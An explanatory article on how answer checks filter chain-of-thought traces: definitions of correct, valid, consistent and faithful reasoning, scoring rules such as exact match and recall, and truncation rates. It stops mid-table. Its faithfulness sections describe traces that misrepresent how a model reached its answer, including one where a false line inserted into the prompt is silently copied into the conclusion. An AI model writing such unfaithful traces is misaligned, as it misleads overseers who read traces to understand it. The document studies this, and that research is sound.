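# Checking that a chain of thought ends in the right answer, and what the check shows about faithful reasoning

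## What a reasoning trace is, and what correct, valid, consistent and faithful mean

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its answer. It may be two lines of calculation for a school arithmetic problem or many pages for a hard competition problem. Models tend to solve multi-step problems more often when they write a trace first. People who study or monitor these models also read the trace because it looks like an account of how the model got its answer.

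People who build training data, and many who study reasoning, sort traces with a quick test called an answer check. They keep a trace if it leads to the answer they already know to be right and discard it otherwise. The test covers only the final answer, and how much it shows about the earlier steps depends on four properties that are easy to confuse: correctness, validity, consistency and faithfulness.

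### From question to trace to answer

The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides a model's work on a problem into a query, a reasoning trace and an answer. The answer may be in a fixed format, such as a boxed number, or in an ordinary closing sentence ("Therefore, John ate 15 apples"). Many models write the trace in one field and the answer in another, so the same answer can appear in both. The stated conclusion is the answer given at the end of the trace, and the delivered answer is the one the model gives after the trace.

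A model writes all of this one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In sampling, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the input for the next step. A setting called temperature (*T*) sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the same question gives essentially the same trace every time. Above zero, samples diverge, so one may open with "Four boxes" and another with "Each box". Because every later token depends on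 the earlier ones, a small difference at the start can lead to a different method and a different result.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the procedure in two lines. For a model *M* and an input *x*, the trace *c* and then the answer *y* come from

*c* ~ *M*( · | *x*)

*y* ~ *M*( · | *x*, *c*)

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from", and the bar means "given". The input *x* appears in both lines because the model still has the question when it produces its answer. Most problems with faithfulness arise because the answer can therefore depend on the trace, directly on the question, or on both.

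### Why data builders keep some samples and discard others

Good worked solutions are hard to obtain in bulk, so a common approach is to sample traces from the model itself at nonzero temperature and compare each final answer with the gold answer, which is the answer that the dataset treats as correct. Traces that match are "accepted" and become training text, and the rest are "rejected". *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) describes this method before proposing a variant. The same comparison can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

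Drawing more samples raises the chance of getting at least one usable trace. If a model solves a problem with probability *q* on each attempt, then *k* independent attempts yield at least one accepted trace with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. For *q* = 0.01 and *k* = 8, that is about 8 percent, close to *kq*. Problems that the model rarely solves therefore add little or nothing to the training set, however valuable their solutions would be.

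The model that writes the traces can be different from the one trained on them. *MatVerse* (2026), which introduces a model for materials science, had stronger "teacher" models solve each problem without seeing the reference answer, and kept only the solutions that passed the check. When a generated problem had no reference answer, it sampled ten solutions from the teacher and kept the problem only if at least six agreed on an answer. Such agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than a match with a reference answer, because a model can repeat the same mistake across samples.

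Checking the answer is attractive because a program can do it millions of times, whereas judging the steps takes more work. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outcome labels, which cover only the final answer, from step labels, which show which parts of the reasoning are valid and which are not.

### Five traces for one question

The five invented samples below respond to this question: *Mira buys 4 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 6 eggs on the way home. How many whole eggs does she have?* The gold answer is 42.

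| Name | Trace | Delivered answer | Correct? | Valid? | Consistent? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain working | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 6 = 42. So 42. | 42 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Carried slip | 4 × 12 = 46. 46 − 6 = 40. So 40. | 40 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Cancelling errors | 4 × 12 = 46. She broke 4. 46 − 4 = 42. So 42. | 42 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Late working | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 6 = 42. So 42. | 42 | yes | yes | yes | no |
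| Mismatch | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 6 = 42. So 42. | 48 | no | yes | no | no |

The last column depends on what happened inside the model, which we can stipulate because the samples are invented. In the plain working, the model computed 48, used it, and got 42. In the carried slip and the cancelling errors, it actually carried the wrong numbers forward. In the late working, the puzzle had appeared many times in the model's training text, so the answer was already fixed before the first token of the trace and would have been 42 whatever the trace contained. In the mismatch, the model got its final answer, 48, by multiplying boxes by eggs, and the subtraction in the trace played no part in it.

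**Correct** is a relation between the delivered answer and the gold answer. It inherits any mistake in the gold answer.

**Valid** reasoning has true steps that support the conclusion. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey found that researchers judge validity in two ways. In factual and commonsense tasks, they ask whether each step follows from the earlier ones, or at least does not contradict them. In mathematics and logic, they ask whether each step is right. The survey uses "groundedness" for agreement with the information in the question. The trace with cancelling errors is neither valid nor grounded, since 4 × 12 is not 46 and the question gives six broken eggs. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) also requires the steps to fit with one another and with the final conclusion. It recommends mechanical tests of validity where possible, such as redoing the arithmetic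 or running a proof checker.

A trace that passes the answer check although its reasoning is invalid is a flawed pass, and the cancelling errors are a small example.

**Consistent** means that the stated conclusion and the delivered answer agree. Neither has to be right, so the carried slip is consistent. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, instructs its automated judge to ignore whether the answer is right and to look only at the last verdict in the trace, so a trace may change course halfway without penalty. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the property more broadly and also counts a sample as inconsistent when the trace offers no substantive evidence for the answer. That broader definition starts to overlap with validity. The table uses the narrow definition, which is easier to keep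 separate from validity.

**Faithful** is the hardest of the four to check. In the table, the plain working and the late working have identical text and the same delivered answer, but only one is faithful. No human or machine could tell which from the text alone.

### What faithfulness requires

The standard definition of faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which covers explanations of language systems in general. A faithful explanation is one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The paper contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A separate component that learns from human-written explanations may produce very convincing text with no guarantee that it describes what the system did. The late working is plausible in the same way.

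Two of their guidelines matter for anyone who filters traces. The first is that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not decide whether it is faithful, because people who already understood the model's process would not need the explanation. The second is that gold answers should not decide it either, because a model's mistakes have causes too, and an explanation can describe them faithfully. By that standard, an answer check is the wrong tool for measuring faithfulness, however accurately it reads the answer.

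Jacovi and Goldberg also pointed out that the field had no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and they doubted that a strict yes-or-no definition would help. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find a case where the two diverge. They called for degrees of faithfulness instead, perhaps by task or by type of input. The table uses "yes" and "no" for convenience because its examples are toy ones.

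More specific requirements appear in Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They treat a faithful trace as a correct simplified causal model of the computation, and they list four criteria:

- *Causal relevance.* The steps must make a difference. If one can replace a step with its negation and the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence.* The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning. A chain of logically correct steps fails if the real reason for the answer lay elsewhere.
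- *Completeness.* The trace must disclose the critical causes of the conclusion. It need not report every internal operation.
- *Soundness.* The reasoning should meet the normal standards of its domain, such as logical correctness.

Their example is a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model works out that the hypotenuse is 13 cm and adds the sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm. Suppose someone inserts the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" into the prompt. The model may copy that sum into its last step and conclude 32 without mentioning where it came from. The trace would then still read like a derivation, even though the conclusion came from the inserted line.

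Barez and colleagues call soundness "not a strict requirement", since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but shortly afterwards they describe the criteria as jointly necessary. As written, these statements contradict each other. The carried slip shows why soundness is better treated as separate from faithfulness. The model computed 46, subtracted 6 and answered 40, and the trace records exactly that. Calling the trace unfaithful would make faithfulness mean the same thing as validity. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish the two, as do Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, who hold that a trace with wrong steps can be faithful if it truthfully shows the model's process.

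Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, express similar demands in terms of paths. Write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer. In faithful reasoning, whatever matters for the answer travels along *P* → *C* → *A*, and a shortcut *P* → *A* bypasses the trace. They ask for three things:

- *Sufficiency:* *H*(*A* | *C*) is low. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so someone who has only the trace can predict the answer.
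- *Completeness:* *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero. *I* is mutual information, so for someone who already has the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing to the prediction.
- *Necessity:* *A* depends causally on *C*, so changing the trace changes the answer.

The first two conditions, sufficiency and completeness, are weaker than they look. Mutual information cannot exceed the initial uncertainty, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is at most *H*(*A* | *C*). A trace that ends "So 42", followed by the answer 42, leaves almost no uncertainty, so it scores well on both conditions even if the model had settled on 42 beforehand. The late working also meets both and fails only on necessity. Jia and colleagues stress that transcripts alone cannot establish necessity. Testing it requires altering the trace and observing what happens to the answer.

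Researchers disagree most about completeness. A model computes with many components in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of words, so the trace has to compress the computation. Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out a factor makes a trace incomplete, which is a different fault from misrepresenting the process. A factor the trace doesn't mention may even have influenced the answer through the trace. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace can omit a great deal, but not something that decided the answer. The dispute is about whether a reader wants a partial account that is true or an account good enough to predict what the model will do next.

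Some papers use "faithfulness" for other properties. *FACT-E* (2026) uses "intra-chain faithfulness" for the logical links between steps and the correctness of their content, which is validity. The study of image-and-text models uses "faithfulness" for agreement between trace and answer, which is consistency. The late working counts as faithful under either usage.

### What an answer check observes

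An answer check directly measures only one of the four properties, correctness, and only in the text it is applied to. A check on the end of the trace accepts four of the five egg samples, including the mismatch, whose delivered answer is wrong. A check on the delivered answer rejects the mismatch and accepts the other three. Both checks reject the carried slip, which is a faithful trace, and accept the late working, which is an unfaithful one. Some checks only approximate correctness by computing token recall, the share of the gold answer's tokens that occur in the text, without evaluating the answer as a claim.

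A builder who checks that the stated conclusion and the delivered answer both match the gold answer has also checked consistency, because the two must then match each other. Checking validity requires inspecting the steps. Faithfulness concerns a process that, as Shen and colleagues note, nobody can observe directly, so researchers have to infer it from how the model behaves when they change the question or the trace.

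## How the check finds and scores the answer at the end of a trace

An answer check is a short program that picks which part of a model's output to search, extracts a candidate answer, normalizes case and punctuation, compares it with the gold answer, and keeps or discards the trace. Every step involves a choice, so two teams that both kept "only the correct traces" may have kept rather different sets.

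The answer to the egg problem is a number, which is easy to compare. Names and phrases are harder to compare, so many of the examples here use another question: *Who was the mother of the king who sealed Magna Carta?* The king was John, and the gold answer is "Eleanor of Aquitaine".

### Which text to search

The program can search the whole trace, the last paragraph, the last sentence, the last fifty tokens or a separate answer field. A wide window finds the answer wherever the model put it, but it also finds answers that the model considered and dropped. For example, if the gold answer is Eleanor of Aquitaine, a wide window finds it in a trace that opens with "Could it be Eleanor of Aquitaine?" but ends with "so the mother was Isabella". A narrow window avoids this mistake but can miss the answer when a trace states its conclusion and then adds a remark such as "She outlived most of her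 children."

Builders can avoid the problem by making the model mark its answer. Aichberger and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a LaTeX box, a typesetting command that a program can find easily. *OCC-RAG* (2026), which trains models to answer questions from supplied documents, uses traces with labelled sections: an analysis of the question, an analysis of the sources, the reasoning, a verdict on whether the question can be answered from the documents, and the answer. Its filter drops any trace with a missing section and then compares only the answer section with the gold answer. Checks like these also test formatting, so a trace with the right answer in the wrong place fails.

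Many models write plain text with no marked answer. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, split each output from three such models at the last blank line and treated everything after it as the answer. If an output had no blank line, they split it at the last line break. If it had neither, they excluded the sample from the measurements that needed an answer.

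A model can also reach its token limit before it concludes. Aichberger and colleagues count a trace that does not end normally as rejected. Grünefeld and colleagues tried to get answers from such traces for two reasoning models. When a trace reached 2,048 tokens without an answer, they inserted the marker that closes the reasoning and gave the model another 512 tokens to answer. They then dropped the traces that still had no answer, which removed about 10 percent of the samples for those two models. The same unfinished trace can therefore be counted as a failure, completed and counted as a success, or excluded, depending on the program used.

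Even reference solutions can fail a check on their last step. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) used a version of GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems) that includes a worked solution for each problem. For experiments that needed a valid solution, it kept only problems whose solution gave the correct answer in its last step. That left 1,194 of 1,319 test problems, so nearly one in ten reference solutions was incomplete.

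### Extracting a candidate answer

For a numerical answer, the program usually needs a single value. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, extracted answers to GSM8K problems with a cascade of four patterns:

1. the contents of a LaTeX box;
2. *X* in "the answer is *X*";
3. *X* in "= *X*" at the end of a line;
4. the last number in the response.

The program tries the patterns in order, from the clearest sign of the model's intended answer to the weakest, and stops at the first one that matches. The egg trace "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 6 = 42. So 42." has no box and no "the answer is", and its only line does not end in an equation. The program therefore uses the last pattern, which takes the last number in the trace, and correctly gets 42. If the model had added "She started with 48" at the end, the last number would be 48, and the check would reject a correct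 trace. If the model had put the two equations on separate lines and stopped there, the third pattern would match both 48 and 42, and the program would need another rule to choose between them.

The choice of extractor can matter a great deal, as experiments with a method called CoT-decoding show. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, took the ten most probable first tokens of a response and let the model continue greedily from each, which gave ten different paths. They then scored each path by how confident the model was in its answer. For an answer of *n* tokens, the confidence is

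Δ = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the most probable and second most probable tokens at each position in the answer, and the sum runs over those positions. In one problem about the price of sixteen glasses, a path that gave "60" straight away had a Δ of 0.058. A path that worked through the discount and reached the correct 64 had a Δ of 0.994. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, picking the path with the highest Δ raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-2 Large from 44 to 72 percent.

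Because Δ is an average over the answer's tokens, the program must locate those tokens. Wang and Zhou describe two ways to do this. One takes the last number in a mathematical response, or the last option when the question offers a fixed set. The other appends "So the answer is" to the response, lets the model continue, and searches the original response for the words of the continuation.

*GCoT-Decoding* (2026) compared the last-number style of rule with a variant that appends "So the answer is:" and scores the continuation, changing only the choice of answer span. With the variant, accuracy on GSM8K and a second arithmetic set often fell back towards that of ordinary greedy decoding, and accuracy on a set of sports questions dropped by 5 to 12 points. The paper attributes this to answer phrases that occur several times in a trace and to small differences in the wording of the appended marker.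 Because the variant also has the model write new text, the extractor may read an answer that the trace never gave.

### Normalising the text and counting shared tokens

A name or phrase has no simple pattern to extract, so programs often compare the words in the window with the words in the gold answer. They first normalise both, commonly by converting the text to lower case, deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and splitting the text at spaces.

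Papers normalise answers differently, and this changes the scores. One of the baselines in *LongRecall* (2025), a study of how to measure whether long answers contain the expected facts, normalises only case and spacing. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, give the answer "The country is Sweden" an F1 score (defined below) of 0.40 when the gold answer is "Sweden". That counts "the" as a word; without it, the score would be 0.50. Normalising can also change an answer's meaning or erase it. Deleting punctuation turns 3.5 into 35 and −6 into 6, and deleting articles turns the multiple-choice answer "A" into nothing.

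Write *G* for the number of tokens in the gold answer, *T* for the number in the text under test, and *O* for the number that they share. A token that occurs twice in the gold answer must occur twice in the text to count twice. The four usual scores are then:

- *Exact match* = 1 if the two normalised strings are identical, and 0 otherwise
- *Precision* = *O* / *T*
- *Recall* = *O* / *G*
- *F1* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*O* / (*T* + *G*)

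*A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) defines recall as true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. This is the same quantity, since each gold token is either in the text (a true positive) or missing from it (a false negative).

A trace might end with "so the mother was Eleanor, Duchess of Aquitaine". After normalisation, this ending has seven tokens: *so, mother, was, eleanor, duchess, of, aquitaine*. They include all three tokens of the gold answer, so precision is 3/7, or 0.43, recall is 3/3, or 1, and F1 is 6/10, or 0.6. Exact match is 0 because the strings differ. A human marker would accept the ending, but only its recall score is perfect.

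A stricter form of recall, labeled "strict recall" in the table, requires the whole gold answer to appear as an unbroken string. The table compares the scores for this ending with those for four less favorable ones.

| Gold answer | Ending | Right? | Exact match | F1 | Recall | Strict recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleanor of Aquitaine | so the mother was Eleanor, Duchess of Aquitaine | yes | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
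| Eleanor of Aquitaine | Eleanor of Castile | no | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Eleanor of Aquitaine | not Eleanor of Aquitaine but Ermengarde | no | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | twelve | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | There is no doubt, so yes | no | 0 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |

Eleanor of Castile was a different queen, who married John's grandson, but her name scores two thirds because it shares "Eleanor" and "of" with the correct answer. Its F1 is higher than that of the correct ending. The denial in the third row gets full recall because a bag-of-words comparison ignores the meaning of "not". It also ignores word order, so "Eleanor, whose sister never ruled any part of Aquitaine" would have a recall of 1 too.

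The program compares spellings, so "twelve" does not match a gold answer of "12". Short gold answers can also match by accident. Words like "no" appear in many kinds of sentences, and a substring search that ignores word boundaries will even find "no" inside "know" and "12" inside "112". Recall over a paragraph of reasoning is therefore almost useless for scoring yes-or-no questions.

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, 2026) uses a rule between these two forms of recall to find documents that contain a gold answer in slightly different words. The rule removes common function words from the answer and the document, trims word endings, and then looks for all *n* remaining answer words, in any order, within a stretch of 2*n* − 1 words. "Eleanor of Aquitaine" leaves two words, so the stretch is three words long, and "Eleanor, Duchess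 of Aquitaine" just fits. The rule would reject a text that mentions Eleanor in one sentence and Aquitaine in the next, but it would still accept the denial.

### Why recall suits long outputs

Recall is popular despite these faults because models tend to write much more than the answer. If a text of *T* tokens contains the whole gold answer of *G* tokens, recall is 1 however long the text is, but F1 is 2*G* / (*T* + *G*), which shrinks as the text grows. For a three-token answer, F1 is 0.6 in a seven-token ending, 0.1 in a 57-token paragraph and about 0.02 in a 300-token trace.

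To measure the effect of wordiness, Chen and colleagues gave one model the same questions about long conversations under three answering instructions. Its average F1 was 18.7 percent under one instruction, 36.1 percent under another and 52.9 percent when it was told to be terse. They attribute the whole difference to answer length.

Adding text can never lower recall, so the choice of window is critical. Recall over the full trace is at least as high as recall over its last sentence, and any name the model considers along the way could match the answer by accident. Measuring precision would penalize the extra text, but it would penalize useful explanation just as much.

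*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives the most direct evidence that recall agrees with human judgement. Faithfulness in its title means agreement with supplied documents, not with a model's internal process. Four models answered factual questions from three datasets using retrieved passages. Graduate students judged 1,200 of the responses, with two judging each one and a third settling disagreements. They accepted 961 and rejected 239. The study compared these verdicts with the automatic scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when a score orders the responses exactly as the humans did and 0 when there is no relation.

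| Score | Mean, accepted responses | Mean, rejected responses | Correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

Recall did better than every other word-counting score and came close to the two model judges, GPT-3.5 (0.61) and GPT-4. Strict recall, which requires an unbroken string, scored 0.53, so that requirement lowered agreement overall. The choice of score could also reverse a ranking. On a dataset of questions that people had typed into Google, the chat model Llama-2 got 0.6 percent on exact match, against 46.6 for a much smaller model trained on that dataset. On recall, Llama-2 was ahead by 59.3 to 54.5.

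Still, a correlation of 0.60 is far from perfect. The responses that the students rejected had a median recall of 0 but a mean of 0.23, so a minority of them must have contained much of the gold answer. The students also saw only cases in which the retrieved passages included the right one, and they accepted four responses in five. A set with more wrong answers would have more cases that recall could score wrongly.

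Ross and colleagues ran a larger comparison, scoring 171,228 answers with exact match, F1, recall and a model judge. They gave the models up to five documents about invented events, so that no model could already know the answers. Recall tracked the judge's scores closely across models and numbers of documents. Exact match and F1 gradually fell as the number of documents grew because the answers became longer, not less correct.

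This result is weaker support for recall than the sample size suggests. The judge's instructions were to accept an answer, when in doubt, if it contained the gold answer. That rule is close to strict recall, so some of the agreement came from the instructions. The answers were also short, because the prompt asked for the shortest correct answer and the program cut responses off at 64 tokens. Both this comparison and the human one scored answers written for a reader. At the end of a reasoning trace, the model may still be comparing candidates, so the gold answer is more likely to appear next to a "not".

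Exact match rejects some correct answers, but in both sets of results it almost never accepts a wrong one. In the human study, only one of the 239 rejected responses matched the gold answer exactly, and among the answers that Ross and colleagues scored, the judge never rejected an exact match.

### Thresholds and second opinions

Recall is a fraction, so filtering traces requires a threshold. With a threshold *t*, a trace passes if it contains at least *tG* of the gold answer's *G* tokens, rounded up to a whole number. A threshold of 0.6 lets Eleanor of Castile pass because two of the three tokens are enough. A threshold of 0.7 requires all three, as does a threshold of 1.

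For short answers, many different thresholds have the same effect. At 0.8, an answer of up to four tokens must appear in full, while an answer of five tokens can have one missing. In two of the three datasets in the human-judgement study, the gold answers average little more than two words, so thresholds of 0.8 and 1 would give the same result for most of them. In the third dataset, the average is eleven words, and a threshold of 0.8 would allow two to be missing, one of which might be the word that matters.

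There is no standard threshold. LongRecall uses a cut-off of 0.4 for one baseline because it worked best on a sample among the values tried, from 0.3 to 0.8. But that baseline measures the longest string shared by two statements, relative to their length, so the cut-off does not carry over to token recall on a trace. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) points out that the threshold used to turn F1 into a yes or no can change how well F1 agrees with people. In its tests, each of three model judges agreed with human judgement more than exact match or F1 did.

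Many filters for training traces compare one extracted answer with the gold answer. *LightReasoner* (2025) uses one of the simplest filters of this kind. Each model writes one trace per GSM8K training problem, and between 4,000 and 7,000 of its traces pass, depending on the model. That range mostly reflects how good the models are at arithmetic rather than a property of the check. *ReGenesis* (2024) filters in a similar way and explicitly assumes that only reasoning that reaches the correct answer is valid.

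Other filters add a model judge, and it makes a difference where they put it. OCC-RAG starts with exact match and sends the failures to a small language model, which compares the two answers and can reinstate the trace. Grünefeld and colleagues did much the same with a larger judge, which could recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal. *QwenLong-L1* (2025), which trains models on long documents by reinforcement learning, computes both verdicts and rewards the model with the higher one:

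reward = max(exact match, judge's verdict)

With scores of 0 and 1, taking the maximum accepts an answer if either test does, so the judge can only add acceptances. This makes sense because exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, but any wrong answer the judge accepts is rewarded. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) relied entirely on a model judge for its evaluations, after comparing the judge and pattern-based extraction with 1,200 human annotations.

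*Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) uses a judge after the answer check. A program first discards every trace whose extracted answer is wrong, and the judge then reads the remaining traces and removes those with invented or spurious steps. Because the judge reads only traces that passed, it cannot recover a correct answer that the program rejected for its unusual format.

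### PathFinder

The filter in *PATHFINDER* (Maram, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2025) does use recall on traces, but on the intermediate answers, not the ending. The goal was to train small models on multi-hop questions, which need several facts in sequence. In the Magna Carta question, for example, the model must find the king before it can look up his mother.

Monte Carlo tree search generated the traces. Each trace alternates between thought steps and sub-question steps. In a thought step, the model works out what it needs to know next or gives the final answer. In a sub-question step, it writes a query, a search program returns three passages from Wikipedia, and the model extracts a sub-answer from them. The tree search samples two versions of every thought step and three of every sub-question step, producing a tree of partial traces.

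The program explores this tree twelve times per question. On each pass it walks down from the root and picks, at every fork, the branch *a* from the current node *s* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) / *N*(*s*, *a*) + *w* √(log *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *Q* is the total reward the branch has earned, and the two *N*s count visits to the branch and to the node. The first term favours branches that have led to correct answers, the second favours branches the search has seldom tried, and the weight *w* sets the balance between them. When a path reaches a final answer, it earns a reward of 1 if the prediction contains the gold answer and 0 if it doesn't. The program then adds the reward to every branch along the path. This check is lenient, like strict recall, and it guides the search as well as sorting the results. Every path that earns a reward of 1 is a candidate for training.

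Traces then go through two filters. The first requires a sub-answer recall of exactly 1, meaning that a trace's sub-question steps must contain all the gold answers the datasets supply for the intermediate questions. A trace on the Magna Carta question might name Richard the Lionheart as the king who sealed the charter and still arrive at Eleanor of Aquitaine, because she was the mother of both Richard and John. That trace would pass a check on the final answer, but the recall filter would reject it because "John" is missing.

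For the second filter, a model judge checks each remaining trace for four kinds of error. Any illogical or unsupported step disqualifies the trace, as does any sub-answer that the retrieved passages do not support. Redundant and irrelevant sub-questions add to an error score. For each question, the program keeps the trace with the lowest score, or the shortest one if there is a tie. The judge was the same model that had written the traces, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, so it may well have missed the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

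Maram and colleagues started with 8,000 questions, half from the dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA and half from MuSiQue, and ended with usable traces for 6,852 of them. The filters removed 14 percent of the questions, but they dropped a question only if they rejected all of its traces, so they could have rejected a much larger share of the traces.

To see what each filter contributed, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three versions of the data and tested it on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The figures are exact-match scores, in percent.

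| Training traces | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace with the right final answer | 71.4 | 28.0 | 39.3 |
| The same, after the sub-answer recall filter | 71.9 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
| After the recall filter and the judge | 75.0 | 32.1 | 39.7 |

The recall filter made little difference. At best, the model got ten more answers right in a thousand, on MuSiQue, and on HotpotQA it got one fewer. Gains that small could easily be chance. The judge added about three points on each of the two datasets that supplied the training questions, but only half a point on HotpotQA, which did not supply any. Even the larger gains can't be attributed to rejection alone, because in the last version the program also picked the trace with the lowest error score instead of the shortest one, and the experiment does not separate the two changes.

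## What the check rejects, and how often it rejects correct answers

An answer check can reject a trace for five reasons. In the egg problem, whose gold answer is 42, a trace might run out of tokens (at "48 − 6 ="), contain no answer that the program can extract ("so most of the eggs survived"), end in a wrong answer (40), end in the right answer in another form ("three and a half dozen"), or reach the right answer and then abandon it (by deciding that broken eggs still count and ending in 48). A typical filter records all five as the same failure, although the fourth answer is correct and the first trace might have reached a correct one.

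### Traces that stop before an answer

The token limit strongly affects how many traces are cut off. In one measurement in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a limit of 512 tokens cut off 3.0 percent of responses, and accuracy was 92.04 percent. Raising the limit to 1,024 reduced the share cut off to 0.2 percent and increased accuracy by 1.14 points, so about two in five of the responses that could now finish were correct.

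Reasoning models often need far more tokens than that. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight responses per problem from eight open models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Four of the models reasoned at length before answering. The table gives their rates on two sets of competition mathematics, MATH-500 and the harder AIME. The rates at 128,000 tokens come from *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding. Those at 2,048 tokens come from *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trained one small model in two ways and so has two rates for each task.

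| Token limit | Model | Task | Responses cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K-Verify | 12.5% and 25.7% |
| 2,048 | Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions) | 35.5% and 41.9% |
| 32,768 | Four reasoning models, 7B to 32B | MATH-500 | 0.3% to 0.6% |
| 32,768 | The same four | AIME | 7.9% to 11.4% |
| 128,000 | Qwen3.8-27B | Coding | 30.0% |
| 128,000 | GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna | Coding | 0% |

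A trace can also stop well before the token limit. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes models that emit the end-of-output token while they are still reasoning. After fine-tuning on another model's traces, Olmo-3-7B left 78.9 percent of its GSM8K traces unfinished. None of these had reached the limit, so a larger one would not have helped.

Default settings can also leave many answers incomplete. In *Same question, different history* (2026), GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer about 23 percent of the time and MiniMax-M2.7 about 80 percent, because both often reached the output limit while still deliberating. Turning deliberation off, and raising the limit for MiniMax-M2.7, increased the rates to about 95 and 99 percent.

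Unfinished traces are often useful. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reran 408 traces with a limit of about 64,000 tokens, and 341 of them reached a valid final answer, though not necessarily the correct one. In the coding study, many of the runs that hit the limit already contained a complete solution.

Finished responses can also lack a usable answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, Gemma-3-12B gave a calculated value instead of an option letter in 7.0 percent of its responses. The next table divides some of Althoubi's responses by outcome, in percent.

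| Model and dataset | Accepted | No usable answer | Answer differs from gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 95.7 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 72.2 | 7.8 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 62.8 | 0.1 | 37.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, GPQA-Diamond | 35.9 | 7.1 | 57.0 |

For Qwen3-8B, missing answers account for 28 percent of the rejections on AIME and almost none on GPQA-Diamond. The length limit cut off 9.2 percent of its AIME responses, but only 7.8 percent had no usable answer, so some of the truncated responses had already stated one.

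### Why "invalid" rates do not compare across papers

A reported rate of 10 percent "invalid" traces may include any mixture of these failures, under any length limit. Papers also treat the failures differently. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, keeps truncated responses in the total and gives them no credit. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* appends an answer marker to a truncated trace, so the model has to answer from unfinished reasoning.

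In the coding study, Qwen3.8-27B solved 66.8 percent of its tasks at a limit of 128,000 tokens when all 500 runs are counted, and 71.8 percent when the 35 runs that produced no code are left out. At a limit of 250,000 tokens, with every run counted, it solved 70.0 percent. To compare two papers fairly, a reader needs to know at least the model, the dataset, the limit, and the rule for missing answers in each. Althoubi recommends reporting truncation separately for each dataset, because an average hides the cases where the limit matters.

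### Right answers that the model abandoned

Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, counted how often a model writes down the right answer and then gives a different one. They tested models on 201 Japanese children's riddles, which mostly depend on wordplay, and used each provider's default token limit. For four models with usable traces, a program searched each wrong response for the gold answer before the final answer line.

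| Model | Wrong responses | Gold answer appeared earlier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
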